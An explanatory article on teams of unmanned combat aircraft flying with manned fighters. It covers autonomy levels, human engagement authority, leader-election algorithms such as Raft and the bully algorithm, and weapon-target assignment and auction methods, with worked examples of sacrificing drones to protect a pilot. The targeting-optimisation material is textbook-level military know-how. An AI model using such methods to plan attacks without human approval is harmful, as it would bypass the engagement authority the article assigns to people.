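# Teams of unmanned combat aircraft: choosing a leader, deciding to engage and sacrificing aircraft to protect manned ones

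## What the aircraft are and the decisions a team of them faces

An unmanned combat aircraft has no crew and can carry weapons. Older technical literature calls it a UCAV, for unmanned combat aerial vehicle. Several countries are developing versions that would fly beside manned fighters. The US Air Force calls both its programme and the aircraft in it Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. Two prototypes first flew in 2025, and the Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), these are large jet-powered machines that could fight other aircraft, strike ground targets, jam enemy electronics or gather intelligence.

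One pilot cannot steer several extra aircraft while flying a fighter in combat. For the unmanned aircraft to work as a group, software on board has to decide which aircraft directs the others, which one attacks each target, and which one takes the greatest risk, as a human flight leader does today.

The best-known armed drones, the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper, are flown by pilots on the ground, often on another continent. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022) puts the staff needed to keep one such patrol going around the clock at roughly 200 people. Commands arrive late because the sensor picture must reach the crew before they can send an order back. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a fixed routine, such as flying a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then returning to base. Crews cope with the delay in present operations, but Penney and her co-authors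 doubt that they could in a fast air battle against China or Russia, which would try to cut the links. Their publisher, the Mitchell Institute, exists to promote air and space power, so its enthusiasm for the new aircraft needs some discounting, but the weaknesses it lists in the old ones are well known.

A pilot gives the newer aircraft orders, and software steers them. In a US test in October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad instructions to a single unmanned YFQ-44A, and its onboard software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. An operator on the ground can also give the orders, as one did for more than four hours in an earlier flight of the other CCA prototype, the YFQ-42A, Air Force Times reported.

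Unmanned combat aircraft are built to be reused, unlike guided missiles, which also fly without a crew but are built for one flight. In *Design of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles and Their Integration*, Kuhnert, Vos and colleagues required their computer-designed aircraft to be reusable so that the study would exclude designs resembling cruise missiles. One of the resulting designs weighs almost ten tonnes at take-off and is 11 metres long. Air forces call a reusable aircraft "attritable" when it is cheap enough that its owner will accept losing it in combat. On every flight of an attritable aircraft, a person or a computer has to decide whether it should come back.

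The first argument for buying such aircraft is cost. The US Air Force has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because its aircraft are expensive to develop, buy and operate. Its officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a manned fighter, and they expect to save on maintenance by doing much of the training virtually. In 2023 one official described a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. At a third of the price, they would cost about as much as 333 more fighters. That figure depends on an estimate by officials who want to buy the aircraft, and prices can rise considerably between the prototype and the aircraft that enter service.

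Greater numbers also give an enemy more to shoot at, so cost affects the safety of crews. Unmanned aircraft could take on the most dangerous work, such as attacking air defences, while the manned fighter stays farther back. They could also serve as decoys that draw attacks away from piloted fighters. Military Times' *US Air Force eyes autonomous Northrop Grumman drone for CCA program* (2026) reports that the Air Force has this role in mind and wants the aircraft to be affordable enough to lose some without breaking its budget.

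### Three levels of autonomy

"Autonomy" covers several abilities, and an aircraft can be strong in one and weak in another. Penney and colleagues sort these abilities by what a combat pilot has to do.

The most basic level is flying the aircraft, which includes keeping it under control, following a route, avoiding storms and collisions, and coping with a failed engine. Airliners have already automated much of this. The next level is carrying out one aircraft's own task, which means pointing sensors, tracking a target, getting into position and releasing a weapon. The October 2026 test with the F-22 belongs at this level because only one unmanned aircraft took part.

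Team-level autonomy is the ability of several aircraft to divide roles and tasks among themselves without a human assigning each one. In a modest version, an unmanned aircraft holds the place in formation that the flight leader gave it and fires when told to. In an ambitious version, software uses data from the whole group to plan what each member does next. Penney and her co-authors also mention that the group might shift the lead from one aircraft to another as its condition and the battle change, and might manoeuvre to protect the manned flight leader.

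They grade each ability separately on a scale from 1 to 5. An imaginary aircraft in their study scores 4 for flying, 2 for its own task and 1 for teamwork. It could plot its own course around a storm but still need a human to tell it where to fly in the formation. When a press release calls a flight "autonomous", readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which of these abilities the aircraft used. Questions about who leads, whom to attack and which aircraft to risk arise only at the team level.

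Grades 1 to 3 on this scale count as automation, in which fixed rules always turn the same input into the same output. Grades 4 and 5 count as autonomy proper, in which software adapts to events and may respond differently on different occasions. That boundary is not much help for team decisions, where the important distinction is whether a person or software assigns the roles, however simple the software is. For example, a group could pick its leader by a fixed rule, such as "the lowest-numbered aircraft that still answers", without a human making the appointment.

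### Who hands out tasks, and who may approve an attack

A team of unmanned aircraft has to choose a coordinator, which is the aircraft that currently assigns tasks within the team. Computer scientists have long studied how connected machines can agree on one coordinator and replace it when it fails, a procedure they call leader election.

The team's engagement decision is whether to attack, hold or withdraw and, if it attacks, which aircraft takes which target. The team may also have to choose which aircraft to put at risk. Sacrifice here means accepting the probable loss of an unmanned aircraft to lower the risk to a manned one. A commander, a pilot or a programmer makes that decision, either on the spot or in advance.

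Engagement authority is the right to approve an attack on a target, and a human holds it under the rules in force. In American doctrine it begins with the commander of a joint force, who may delegate it to subordinate commanders. Being elected coordinator by the other aircraft does not give an aircraft any of this authority. The coordinator may work out that U4 is best placed to attack a certain hostile aircraft, but a human must still approve the attack.

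A weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack. The usual example is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks the target and launches the missile, which then guides itself there. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the official American wording, under which such weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. If a pilot may approve four hostile aircraft as one group, software could still decide which unmanned aircraft in a team attacks which of the four, and the pilot would have approved the attack without seeing the pairings.

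With a human on the loop, the weapon can start an attack by itself, but operators can "monitor and halt" the engagement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A warship's automatic defence gun works this way when its crew switches it to automatic. It detects an incoming missile and opens fire, and a sailor at the console can order it to stop if he notices the need in time. US policy does not prohibit weapons that go further and attack without human intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

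The terms for the human role are easy to misread. When Penney and her co-authors write that humans will be "on the loop", they mean for control of the aircraft's movements. They add that humans will still have to consent to any use of weapons, so the same pilot can be on the loop for flying and in the loop for shooting. "Semi-autonomous" is even easier to misread, because its meaning differs between documents. Military Times uses it for aircraft that can "fly and attack on their own with minimal direction from nearby pilots", whereas in American weapons policy it describes a weapon that attacks only what a human has selected.

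### One fighter and five unmanned aircraft

In a small example, one manned fighter flies with five unmanned aircraft, U1 to U5, which start out identical and armed. U1 begins as coordinator. The fighter's pilot holds engagement authority, so the unmanned aircraft may attack only with the pilot's approval. A group of hostile aircraft approaches. Such an opponent is realistic because air-to-air combat is the US Air Force's priority for its first CCA, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype* (2026).

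Six aircraft have fifteen radio links between them, one for each pair, and any link may drop out and return. When U3 stops answering, the others cannot tell at once whether the enemy has shot it down or it is unharmed but out of contact.

The team has five unmanned aircraft, rather than the two per fighter in the Air Force's notional plan, so that it can still make decisions after losing some of them. Many group decision procedures require a quorum, the minimum number of members that must agree before a decision counts, usually more than half. A team of two needs both members to agree, so losing either one blocks every decision. A team of five needs only three, so it can lose two and still decide.

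Suppose now that a hostile missile threatens the manned fighter and that U1 is best placed to draw it away. If U1 does so and is lost, the team loses an aircraft and its coordinator at once. The four survivors must elect a new coordinator, and until they do, nobody is assigning targets. U4 and U5 may both go after the same hostile aircraft while another gets through unopposed.

The team might send U3 instead. This would keep its coordinator, but if U3 is farther away, it is less likely to draw off the missile. The better choice for protecting the pilot depends on how quickly the others could replace U1 as coordinator and how much the pilot needs a coordinated team in the next minute. All five aircraft cost the same, but some are less expendable than others because of the jobs they are doing at the time.

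Earlier decisions limit later ones. If U1, the coordinator, has already sent U2, U3 and U4 forward to attack, only U1 and U5 remain near the fighter as candidates for sacrifice. Sacrifices can also affect the decision to engage. A team that has just lost two aircraft protecting the pilot may have too few left for its planned attack, so withdrawal becomes the better choice. A team that withdraws early may never have to sacrifice any aircraft.

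A break in communications can also separate the coordinator's role from the authority to engage. Engineers call such a break a partition when it splits a team into groups that cannot reach each other. Suppose a partition leaves the fighter, U1 and U2 on one side and U3, U4 and U5 on the other. The second group has a majority of the five unmanned aircraft, so it can elect a new coordinator to assign positions and sensor tasks. But it cannot reach the pilot, so it has no one with the authority to approve an attack, and a better election procedure would not change that. The pilot can still approve an attack, but only two unmanned aircraft remain to carry it out, too few for a quorum.

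Evidence about these decisions comes from mathematical proofs, simulations and flight tests, each of which has limits. A proof that an election always produces exactly one coordinator holds only under its assumptions, for instance that messages arrive within a known time. Simulation results hold only for the model used. Kuhnert and colleagues found that adding unmanned aircraft to a manned formation markedly improved mission outcomes, but this was in a simulation of a scenario they devised about a captured airfield and its air defences. A flight test provides evidence only about what was flown. In the US Navy trial of December 2025 described in Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, two real target drones, directed by a simulated F/A-18 fighter, defended patrol areas against two simulated adversary aircraft.

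## How a team can choose and replace its leader

The simplest way to choose a leader is to list the order of succession before take-off. In manned formations, the flight briefing names a leader and a deputy, who takes over if the leader drops out. Five unmanned aircraft could carry a similar list, with U1 first, U2 next and U5 last. The team could then replace its leader without sending radio messages, and the pilot of the manned fighter would know the order in advance.

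The list works as long as all the aircraft have the same information about which aircraft are lost. Suppose U2 stops receiving signals from U1, although U1 is unharmed and still in contact with the other three. U2 is next on its list, so it starts assigning tasks while U1 is still doing so. Human crews would sort this out by talking, but software needs a procedure for finding out which aircraft are still there and telling all of them the result.

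### The bully algorithm

*Elections in a Distributed Computing System* (Garcia-Molina, 1982) gives one of the best-known procedures for choosing a leader. It is called the bully algorithm because the working member with the highest priority forces the others to accept it as coordinator. The paper is about computer networks, and one of its examples is a group of sensor stations that track a moving object together and must redistribute the work when a station fails.

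Suppose a team of five aircraft, ranked in priority from U1 (highest) to U5 (lowest), loses its coordinator, U1. U4 notices and contacts every aircraft above it: U1, U2 and U3. U2 and U3 answer, so U4 drops its bid to lead and waits. U2 has also noticed the silence and contacts U1, the only aircraft above it. After a fixed time T without an answer, U2 treats U1 as lost. It orders U3, U4 and U5 to stop work on the team's tasks, announces that it is now the coordinator, and hands out new tasks. The order to stop comes first because U2 does not know what the others were doing, and one of them may be halfway through its own bid. If U1's computer has only crashed and restarts, U1 runs the same procedure and becomes coordinator again.

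Garcia-Molina proved that working members never recognise two different coordinators at once, and that they will eventually have one if nothing else fails during the election. The proof assumes that no member ever pauses, that every message to a working member gets through, and that the sender receives an acknowledgement within T. A member that doesn't acknowledge a message in that time must therefore have failed. Garcia-Molina thought these assumptions reasonable for very reliable cable networks. Aircraft in combat can't rely on them, because a turn or enemy jamming can cut off radio contact with an aircraft that is still working.

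He showed that no election procedure can provide both guarantees without these two assumptions. If U1 is working but out of contact, the other aircraft cannot tell whether it has been lost. Electing a replacement would then give the team two coordinators. But if they wait, they will also wait when U1 really has been shot down, and the team will never get a new coordinator.

Garcia-Molina's second procedure, the invitation algorithm, therefore allows several coordinators at once. Aircraft that can communicate with each other form a group, elect a coordinator and mark their messages with a group number. The coordinators periodically check for other groups and invite them to merge. In his example, a group of six loses its coordinator, member 6. Member 3 joins member 4, members 1 and 2 join member 5, and the two groups later merge. Stoller (2000) found a flaw in Garcia-Molina's definition of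 what an election should achieve when links can fail, and proposed a new definition.

Having several coordinators may do no harm if their groups are searching different areas. For actions that should not happen twice, Garcia-Molina described a common safeguard: only a group that contains a majority of the entire membership may carry them out, since two groups cannot both have a majority.

### Raft

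Raft builds that majority rule into the election. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft for groups of servers that must keep identical records even when some crash. *SwarmRaft* (2025) proposed using it for drone swarms with poor satellite navigation.

Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term has at most one coordinator. The coordinator sends the other members a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each of them restarts a timer when it receives one. If a member's timer runs out, the member raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each member has one vote per term and gives it to the first eligible candidate that asks. A candidate with votes from more than half of the full membership becomes coordinator. All messages carry a term number, so a former coordinator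 that comes back into contact finds out that its term is over and steps down.

The vote can split if U1 is lost and U2 and U3 stand at the same moment, because each may get one vote besides its own and neither reaches the three needed to win. To make this rare, each member picks its waiting time at random, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so that one usually asks for votes before the others start. Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the coordinator of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged ties. Elections consistently took more than 10 seconds when all the waiting times were equal, but with only five milliseconds of random variation, the group was typically without a coordinator for 287 milliseconds.

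A candidate's record of decisions must also be up to date. In Raft, the coordinator records each decision and sends it to the others, and the decision is confirmed once a majority has stored it. Members do not vote for a candidate whose record is older than their own. Suppose U1 assigned U4 to a hostile aircraft and was then lost, after U2 and U4 had stored the assignment but without U3 or U5 receiving it. If U3 stands for election, U2 and U4 will not vote for it, so it can get only its own vote and U5's, which are too few to win. The new coordinator must therefore be U2 or U4, both of which have a record of the assignment. A succession list does not guarantee this, since the next aircraft on the list may have missed the last message.

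### Losses and broken links

A team of five can lose two aircraft and still elect a coordinator, though the remaining three must all vote for the same candidate. After a third loss, the two survivors cannot elect anyone, even if they can communicate perfectly, because Raft requires votes from a majority of the original five.

A team can remove lost aircraft from its membership list so that they no longer count towards a majority, but the members must agree on the change together. If each aircraft changed its own list, a break in communications could create two coordinators. U1 and U2 would remove the other three and elect a coordinator by a majority of their list of two, while U3, U4 and U5 would remove U1 and U2 and elect another by a majority of their list of three. Raft therefore changes the membership by a formal decision in two stages. In the first stage, any decision needs a majority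 of the old list and a majority of the new one. The members switch to the new list alone only after they have confirmed the first stage.

If U1 and U2 are lost, the other three aircraft can elect a coordinator and cut the membership to three. This takes all three of their votes, because three is the smallest majority of the original five. After that, two votes are enough, so the team can lose one more aircraft and still elect a coordinator. But the team must cut the membership before it loses a third aircraft, which is impossible if one attack destroys three.

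The formal change is safe even if U1 and U2 turn out to be alive. They have only two votes on the old list, so they could not have elected a rival leader in the meantime.

In the partition from the earlier example, the fighter, U1 and U2 are on one side and U3, U4 and U5 are on the other. Under the bully algorithm, U1 remains coordinator for U2. U3 gets no answer from U1 or U2 within the time limit, so it takes charge of U4 and U5. The team then has two coordinators, and their orders may conflict.

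Under Raft, U3, U4 and U5 have the three votes they need and elect one of themselves. U1 has received no message about the new term, so it may keep sending heartbeats to U2, but it cannot confirm a new assignment because only two aircraft can store it. The team's only working coordinator is therefore on the far side of the break from the pilot. U1 and U2 are still in contact with the fighter, but the pilot would have to give them tasks one by one. Law and policy determine what the larger group may do without a pilot.

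Giving the fighter a vote would not help, because a team of six needs four votes to elect a leader and the partition would leave three members on each side. A team of six also survives no more losses than a team of five, which is why designers of such systems usually prefer odd numbers. Even a team of five has no majority if it breaks into groups of two, two and one, as Garcia-Molina warned in 1982.

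The choice between the two methods depends on whether it is worse to have two leaders at once or to have none for a time. Two coordinators are better than none for dividing up a search, but when targets are being assigned, duplicated or contradictory orders could be worse than a pause.

### How long to wait before replacing a silent leader

Designers have to decide how long an aircraft waits for a missing heartbeat before it calls an election. Raft accepts no new decisions until the election is over (*ESCAPE to Precaution against Leader Failures*, 2022). If the aircraft fly at 250 metres per second, or 900 kilometres an hour, each covers about 72 metres in 287 milliseconds. In the 10 seconds or more that servers needed when their waiting times were equal, each would cover at least 2.5 kilometres, and a hostile group approaching at the same speed would be at least 5 kilometres closer.

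Those times come from servers with message round trips of about 15 milliseconds and no fading radio signals. Suppose that U1 banks and its wing blocks its antenna for one second. If the others wait at most 300 milliseconds, they replace a working coordinator, and they may do it again when its successor banks. If they wait three seconds, the signal returns before anyone calls an election. But if U1 has been shot down, the survivors fly 750 metres before any of them asks for votes.

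The recommended timeout in Raft is about ten times as long as a round of messages and a few orders of magnitude shorter than the average time a member runs before failing. Servers easily meet the second condition because they typically run for months. If a round of radio messages takes 100 milliseconds, the timeout should be about a second, and each aircraft should last on average at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A team of five that loses an aircraft every two minutes falls short, because each aircraft lasts about ten minutes on average.

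Missing that target would matter less than it seems, because a team whose coordinator lasts ten minutes on average is uncoordinated for only a second or two every ten minutes. However, those seconds are most likely to come in the middle of an attack, when the enemy is most likely to destroy the coordinator. Radio fades are probably the greater nuisance, since they can interrupt the team many times in a flight even when no aircraft is lost.

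One aircraft with a faulty radio can force the whole team to hold an election. *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) notes that an isolated member can reach its timeout and start an election while the coordinator is still alive. Raft partly guards against this by having members ignore requests for votes if they have just received a heartbeat. But the isolated member, say U3, has already raised its own term number. When its link returns, it answers a heartbeat from the leader, U1, with the higher number. U1 then steps down, as Raft's rules require, and the team has to elect a leader again.

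Aircraft could also learn how long to wait. López, Rajsbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Leader Election in Arbitrarily Connected Networks*, studied links that lose or delay most messages but still deliver at least one in every K within a time D. If the coordinator sends a message every T seconds, the longest gap between arrivals is

(K − 1) × T + D.

If the coordinator sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, at least one in five gets through, and the delay is at most 50 milliseconds, the gap is never longer than 450 milliseconds, so a timeout of half a second would never cause the team to replace a working coordinator. In practice the aircraft don't know these limits on loss and delay. In the procedure López and colleagues describe, a member therefore doubles its timeout whenever a message arrives after the timer has run out, and false alarms eventually stop. But the timeouts never shrink,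 so a team that has flown through heavy interference will be slower to notice when it really loses its coordinator.

### What the theory rules out

The difficulty of telling a lost aircraft from a silent one lies behind a famous result in computer science. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered members that must agree on a yes-or-no value when messages can take any length of time to arrive. They proved that, even if only one member is faulty, some unlucky order of delays can keep any procedure from ever reaching a decision, though this does not make agreement unlikely.

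All the ways around this result require further assumptions. Fischer and his co-authors acknowledged that the problem can be solved if messages always arrive within a known time. López and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that enough links eventually deliver some messages on time. Their goal is also weaker, because members may disagree about the coordinator for a while, provided that they all eventually settle on the same working one.

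Raft guarantees that no term ever has two coordinators and that no two members act on conflicting confirmed decisions, however long the delays. It doesn't guarantee that the team will always have a coordinator, because that depends on timing. Five aircraft under heavy jamming could therefore be left without any confirmed orders, so a commander who needs them to act regardless has to give them instructions in advance for the time when they have no coordinator.

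In *Robust Leader Election in a Fast-Changing World*, Augustine, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013) found that when a network's members and links keep changing, the time needed to elect a leader with high probability grows in proportion to D log n. Here n is the largest number of members, and D is the time a message needs to reach everyone who stays in the network. If D stays the same, going from five aircraft to 25 only doubles the election time, but if messages take ten times as long to spread, so does the election. Good links therefore matter more to election time than a small team does. If D has no limit, electing a leader in such a network is impossible.

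The discussion so far has assumed, as Garcia-Molina and Raft's designers do, that every aircraft either sends true information or sends nothing. A damaged computer, or an enemy who has gained control of an aircraft, might break this assumption by sending different information to different aircraft.

One such aircraft is enough to make Raft fail in a team of five. Suppose U2 and U4 both stand for election. U3 votes for U2, and U5 votes for U4. If U1 is faulty and votes for both, each candidate has three votes, including its own, and the team has two coordinators in the same term.

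Some procedures tolerate false messages, but they need more members. In what is known as the Byzantine generals problem, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may send false messages. Three aircraft are therefore too few to tolerate even one that sends false messages. If U1 tells U2 to go north, and U3 reports to U2 that U1 said south, U2 cannot tell from these messages whether U1 gave contradictory orders or U3 misreported them. With a fourth aircraft, the reliable ones can compare reports and follow the majority. The 3f + 1 minimum applies when members can misreport messages without detection. Smaller groups can reach agreement if messages arrive on time and each carries a digital signature that only its sender can produce.

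The table shows how many losses Raft can survive without changing its membership, and how many false senders a procedure designed to handle them could tolerate with unsigned messages.

| Aircraft in the team | Votes needed | Losses survived | False senders tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A team of five could thus cope with one aircraft that sends false messages, but if it loses two honest aircraft, the remaining three cannot. A small team that has taken losses has to rely on other protections, such as signatures or the pilot noticing that something is wrong.

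### Choosing the best-placed aircraft

The elections described so far do not test whether the chosen coordinator is a good one. Rutgers University's *Distributed Agreement* explains that basic procedures treat all candidates as equally capable. In combat, however, one aircraft may have a damaged sensor, another may be short of fuel, and a third may be too far forward to stay in contact with the rest.

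In Raft, members vote for the first candidate whose request reaches them. Over radio, the winner is therefore likely to be the aircraft with the fastest and most reliable links, as *D-CAST* (2024) observes. An aircraft in the middle of the formation would often have an advantage. This preference for good links is useful but accidental, and the vote does not take fuel or sensors into account.

A team could instead score each aircraft on its sensors, fuel, communication links and position, and appoint the highest scorer as leader. How much weight to give each quality is a matter of judgement, because the qualities can conflict. For example, the aircraft with the best view of the enemy may also be the most exposed to attack.

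The scores also change during the flight. The Rutgers text warns that two members must never pick different winners, whatever the criterion. Fixed serial numbers easily meet this requirement. With scores, U3 and U5 may rank the candidates differently because U5 has U4's current position and U3 has a slightly older one. A majority vote prevents two winners, but disagreement about the scores can still split the votes and delay the result.

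Ongaro and Ousterhout originally planned to rank candidates in Raft, with lower-ranked ones giving way to higher-ranked ones. But a lower-ranked server might have to stand again if the higher-ranked one failed, and if it stood too soon it could undo progress towards electing a leader. Each correction exposed new problems, so they settled on random waiting times instead. Their experience suggests that even a fixed ranking is harder to build into an election than it looks.

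Two aircraft with similar scores can also keep taking the lead from each other. Suppose U2 scores 70 and U4 scores 68, and both scores move up and down by three points as the aircraft turn. U4's score can repeatedly rise above U2's and fall back below it. If the lead changes every two seconds and each handover takes half a second, the team has no coordinator for a quarter of the time, even though either aircraft could have led almost equally well without the changes.

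The team can reduce this switching by requiring a margin. For example, it might replace U2 only if another aircraft leads by ten points, perhaps for several seconds in a row. Small changes in the scores of U2 and U4 then no longer cause a handover. A thermostat set to 20 degrees works similarly, and may switch the heating on at 19 and off at 21 so that it does not keep turning on and off. However, the team may then keep a coordinator that is up to ten points worse than the best aircraft available. A slower or riskier handover justifies a wider margin.

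Sidik, Puzis and colleagues (2018), in *PALE*, dealt with a related problem, in which the strongest candidates keep failing and coming back. They add a reward for staying in contact:

rank = w × stability + physical score.

In this version, the physical score reflects the computer's speed and memory, and a member's stability count rises each time it detects that the leading candidate has disappeared. A member that drops out starts again from its physical score. Suppose U2 has a physical score of 0.90 but an unreliable computer, U5 has a steady 0.65, and w, the weight on the stability count, is 0.1. After U2 has failed three times, U5's rank is 0.95, so U2 can no longer displace it by rejoining. A larger w would let U5 overtake U2 sooner, but it would also make rank depend more on stability and less on computing ability.

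Once a member has won, Sidik and colleagues set its rank to infinity, so that no challenger can displace it while it keeps working. Augustine and colleagues likewise let members abandon a coordinator only if it has left the network. Both rules amount to an infinitely wide switching margin. This suits a sensor network, where any working coordinator will do, better than a combat team, whose coordinator might be running out of fuel or be the best aircraft to sacrifice. In those cases it would be better for the coordinator to hand over while it can still pass on what it knows than for the others to wait until it goes silent.

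### Doing without a leader

If replacing a coordinator is too difficult, the team might do better without one. Each aircraft would then follow the same rules, using data from its own sensors and its neighbours. The team would not need an election after losing an aircraft, and the enemy could not disrupt it by targeting a coordinator. Aircraft can also divide tasks by auction, though some auctions still need an auctioneer.

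In 1982, Garcia-Molina wrote that stopping to reorganise is probably not worthwhile where failures are very common, and that a system must be able to continue through failures if its work cannot stop even for a few seconds. Both conditions fit air combat well. In his example, sensor stations could use a tracking method that still works with gaps in the data, instead of appointing a leader to fill them. He also expected such methods to be more complex and less efficient when nothing is failing.

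Oğuz (2025), in *Resilient coordination in aerial robot swarms*, describes drawbacks of both central and distributed control. A central controller is a single point of failure and copes badly with large numbers of aircraft. Without one, each aircraft acts on partial information, and agreement spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If the situation changes faster than agreement can spread, the group never catches up. Fast-moving aircraft are especially prone to this problem. Most research on coordinating aerial swarms still relies on simulation.

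The argument about large numbers is weak for a team of five, because the coordinator has only four others to direct. Poor communication links are a better reason to do without a coordinator, but leaderless methods need links too. If U2 and U5 apply the same rule to different information about the battle, they can choose the same target as easily as if they had two coordinators.

Oğuz and his co-workers favour a compromise in which robots form temporary hierarchies. One robot acts as the "brain" of its group, the groups can split or merge, and any robot can take over if the brain fails. They demonstrated this with a mixed group of small drones and ground robots. Oğuz notes that using the method with large groups made up only of drones would need further work, because their positions and connections change much faster.

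A combat team could also depend less on its coordinator from moment to moment. If every aircraft stores its last confirmed task and continues it during an election, the team loses only the ability to change its plan. That may hardly matter over 72 metres of flight, but the old plan may no longer fit the battle after several kilometres with hostile aircraft manoeuvring.

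## How a team can decide whom to engage

A coordinator mostly sends the other aircraft a list of which aircraft should attack which target. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied how to draw up the best list, which they call the weapon-target assignment problem.

In the standard version, each target has a value, which is a number for how much it matters to destroy it. Each weapon has a known chance of hitting each target, and one hit destroys it. A target survives only if every weapon fired at it misses. The best assignment is the one that leaves the least value surviving on average. As Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes it, this means minimising the sum, over all targets, of

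value × chance of surviving.

Suppose two hostile aircraft approach, H1 with a value of 10 and H2 with a value of 6. U2, U3 and U4 have one missile each, and each missile has a 0.5 chance of hitting either target. If two missiles go to H1, its chance of surviving is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves an expected 2.5 of its value. The third missile goes to H2 and leaves an expected 3 of its value, so the total is 5.5. Every other way of dividing the missiles leaves more.

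| Missiles at H1 | Missiles at H2 | Surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.75 |

Each further missile at the same target removes fewer points than the one before. The first missile at H1 removes 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, compared with 3, 1.5 and 0.75 at H2. A planner can therefore assign the missiles one at a time, always to the target where the next one removes the most points. Here the first missile goes to H1, the second to H2 and the third to H1 again. This method always finds the best assignment when all the weapons are identical.

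The numbers in the sum are partly guesswork. *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty* (2021) points out that most studies treat them as known, although real military data come from training, tests, past events and personal experience. Rough guesses are good enough in this example, because two missiles at H1 and one at H2 remain the best division for any hit chance above about 0.23 or, with the hit chance at 0.5, for any value of H2 between 2.5 and 10.

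The choice of what to minimise can matter more. A plan with a low total may still let through a target that must be stopped, so Norkin also considers requiring a minimum chance of hitting a particular target. If the team must have at least an 85% chance of hitting H1, it has to send all three missiles there, and H2 gets through. Norkin's other option is to maximise the chance of hitting every target. The values then no longer affect the calculation, and sending two missiles to H1 and one to H2 is no better than the reverse. People have to choose among these goals before software can look for the best plan.

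### Why large cases are hard

The one-at-a-time method can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose H1 and H2 are both worth 10 points. U2 has a 0.9 chance of hitting H1 and a 0.8 chance of hitting H2. U3 has a 0.8 chance of hitting H1 but only a 0.1 chance of hitting H2, which is almost out of its reach. The method first sends U2 to H1, because that removes 9 points. The best remaining use of U3 is against H2, which removes 1 point, so 10 of the 20 points survive. If U2 had attacked H2 and U3 had attacked H1, each would have removed 8 points and only 4 would have survived.

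A computer may have to compare many combinations to be certain of the best answer. Five aircraft with one missile each can attack four targets in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 ways, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ ways, and checking a billion per second would take a computer over three billion years.

Better methods rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* described cases with 20 weapons and 20 targets as too large for the exact methods then available. Researchers have since made much progress. Norkin cites a fast exact method and work on very large cases. His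 own approach replaces the curved formula with straight-line pieces that standard software can handle, as accurately as the user wants. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper mainly about hazardous materials, showed that when the number of targets is fixed, a computer can get as close to the best answer as desired in a manageable time.

A coordinator with four other aircraft would therefore seldom lack computing power. The difficulty is getting the right numbers from the others and sending back the result before the situation changes.

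### Sharing out targets by auction

Aircraft without a coordinator can use an auction to avoid choosing the same target. This works because they only have to agree on the highest bidder, even if they disagree about where the enemy is. The best-known such auction is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles in general (*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, 2009).

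The algorithm alternates between bidding and conflict resolution. In the bidding stage, each aircraft makes an ordered list of tasks for itself, called a bundle. It starts with the task that would add most to its score and bids that amount. It then works out how much each remaining task would add, given those already on its list, and repeats the process until the list is full. It may add a task only if its bid is higher than any other bid it knows of.

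In the conflict-resolution stage, each aircraft sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task and which aircraft made it. The neighbours pass this on, and a fixed rule settles ties. An aircraft that has lost a task removes it from its bundle, along with every task it added later. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) explains that the later tasks must be removed because their scores depended on the earlier ones.

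Suppose there are three tasks, H1, H2 and H3. U2 bids 8 for H1 and then 5 for H3, while U3 bids 9 for H1 and 6 for H2. When they exchange bids, U2 loses H1 to U3. It also gives up H3, because its bid of 5 was based on flying there from H1. H3 is closer to U2's present position than to H1, which makes it worth 6 to U2, so U2 bids 6 and wins it. U3 now has H1 and H2, and U2 has H3, without any aircraft acting as coordinator.

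Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the bidding always ends with each task going to at most one aircraft. The result is also guaranteed to score at least half as much as the best possible assignment. In the version with uncertain outcomes in *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022), this guarantee applies to the expected score, so an unlucky team can still do worse.

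A guarantee of half the best possible result can also leave much more enemy value surviving than necessary. In the earlier case where U2 should have taken H2, the auction makes the same mistake as the one-at-a-time method. U2 wins H1 with a bid of 9, and U3, which bid 8, is left with a target it will probably miss. The team removes 10 points out of a possible 16, well within the guarantee, but leaves two and a half times as much enemy value as the best assignment would.

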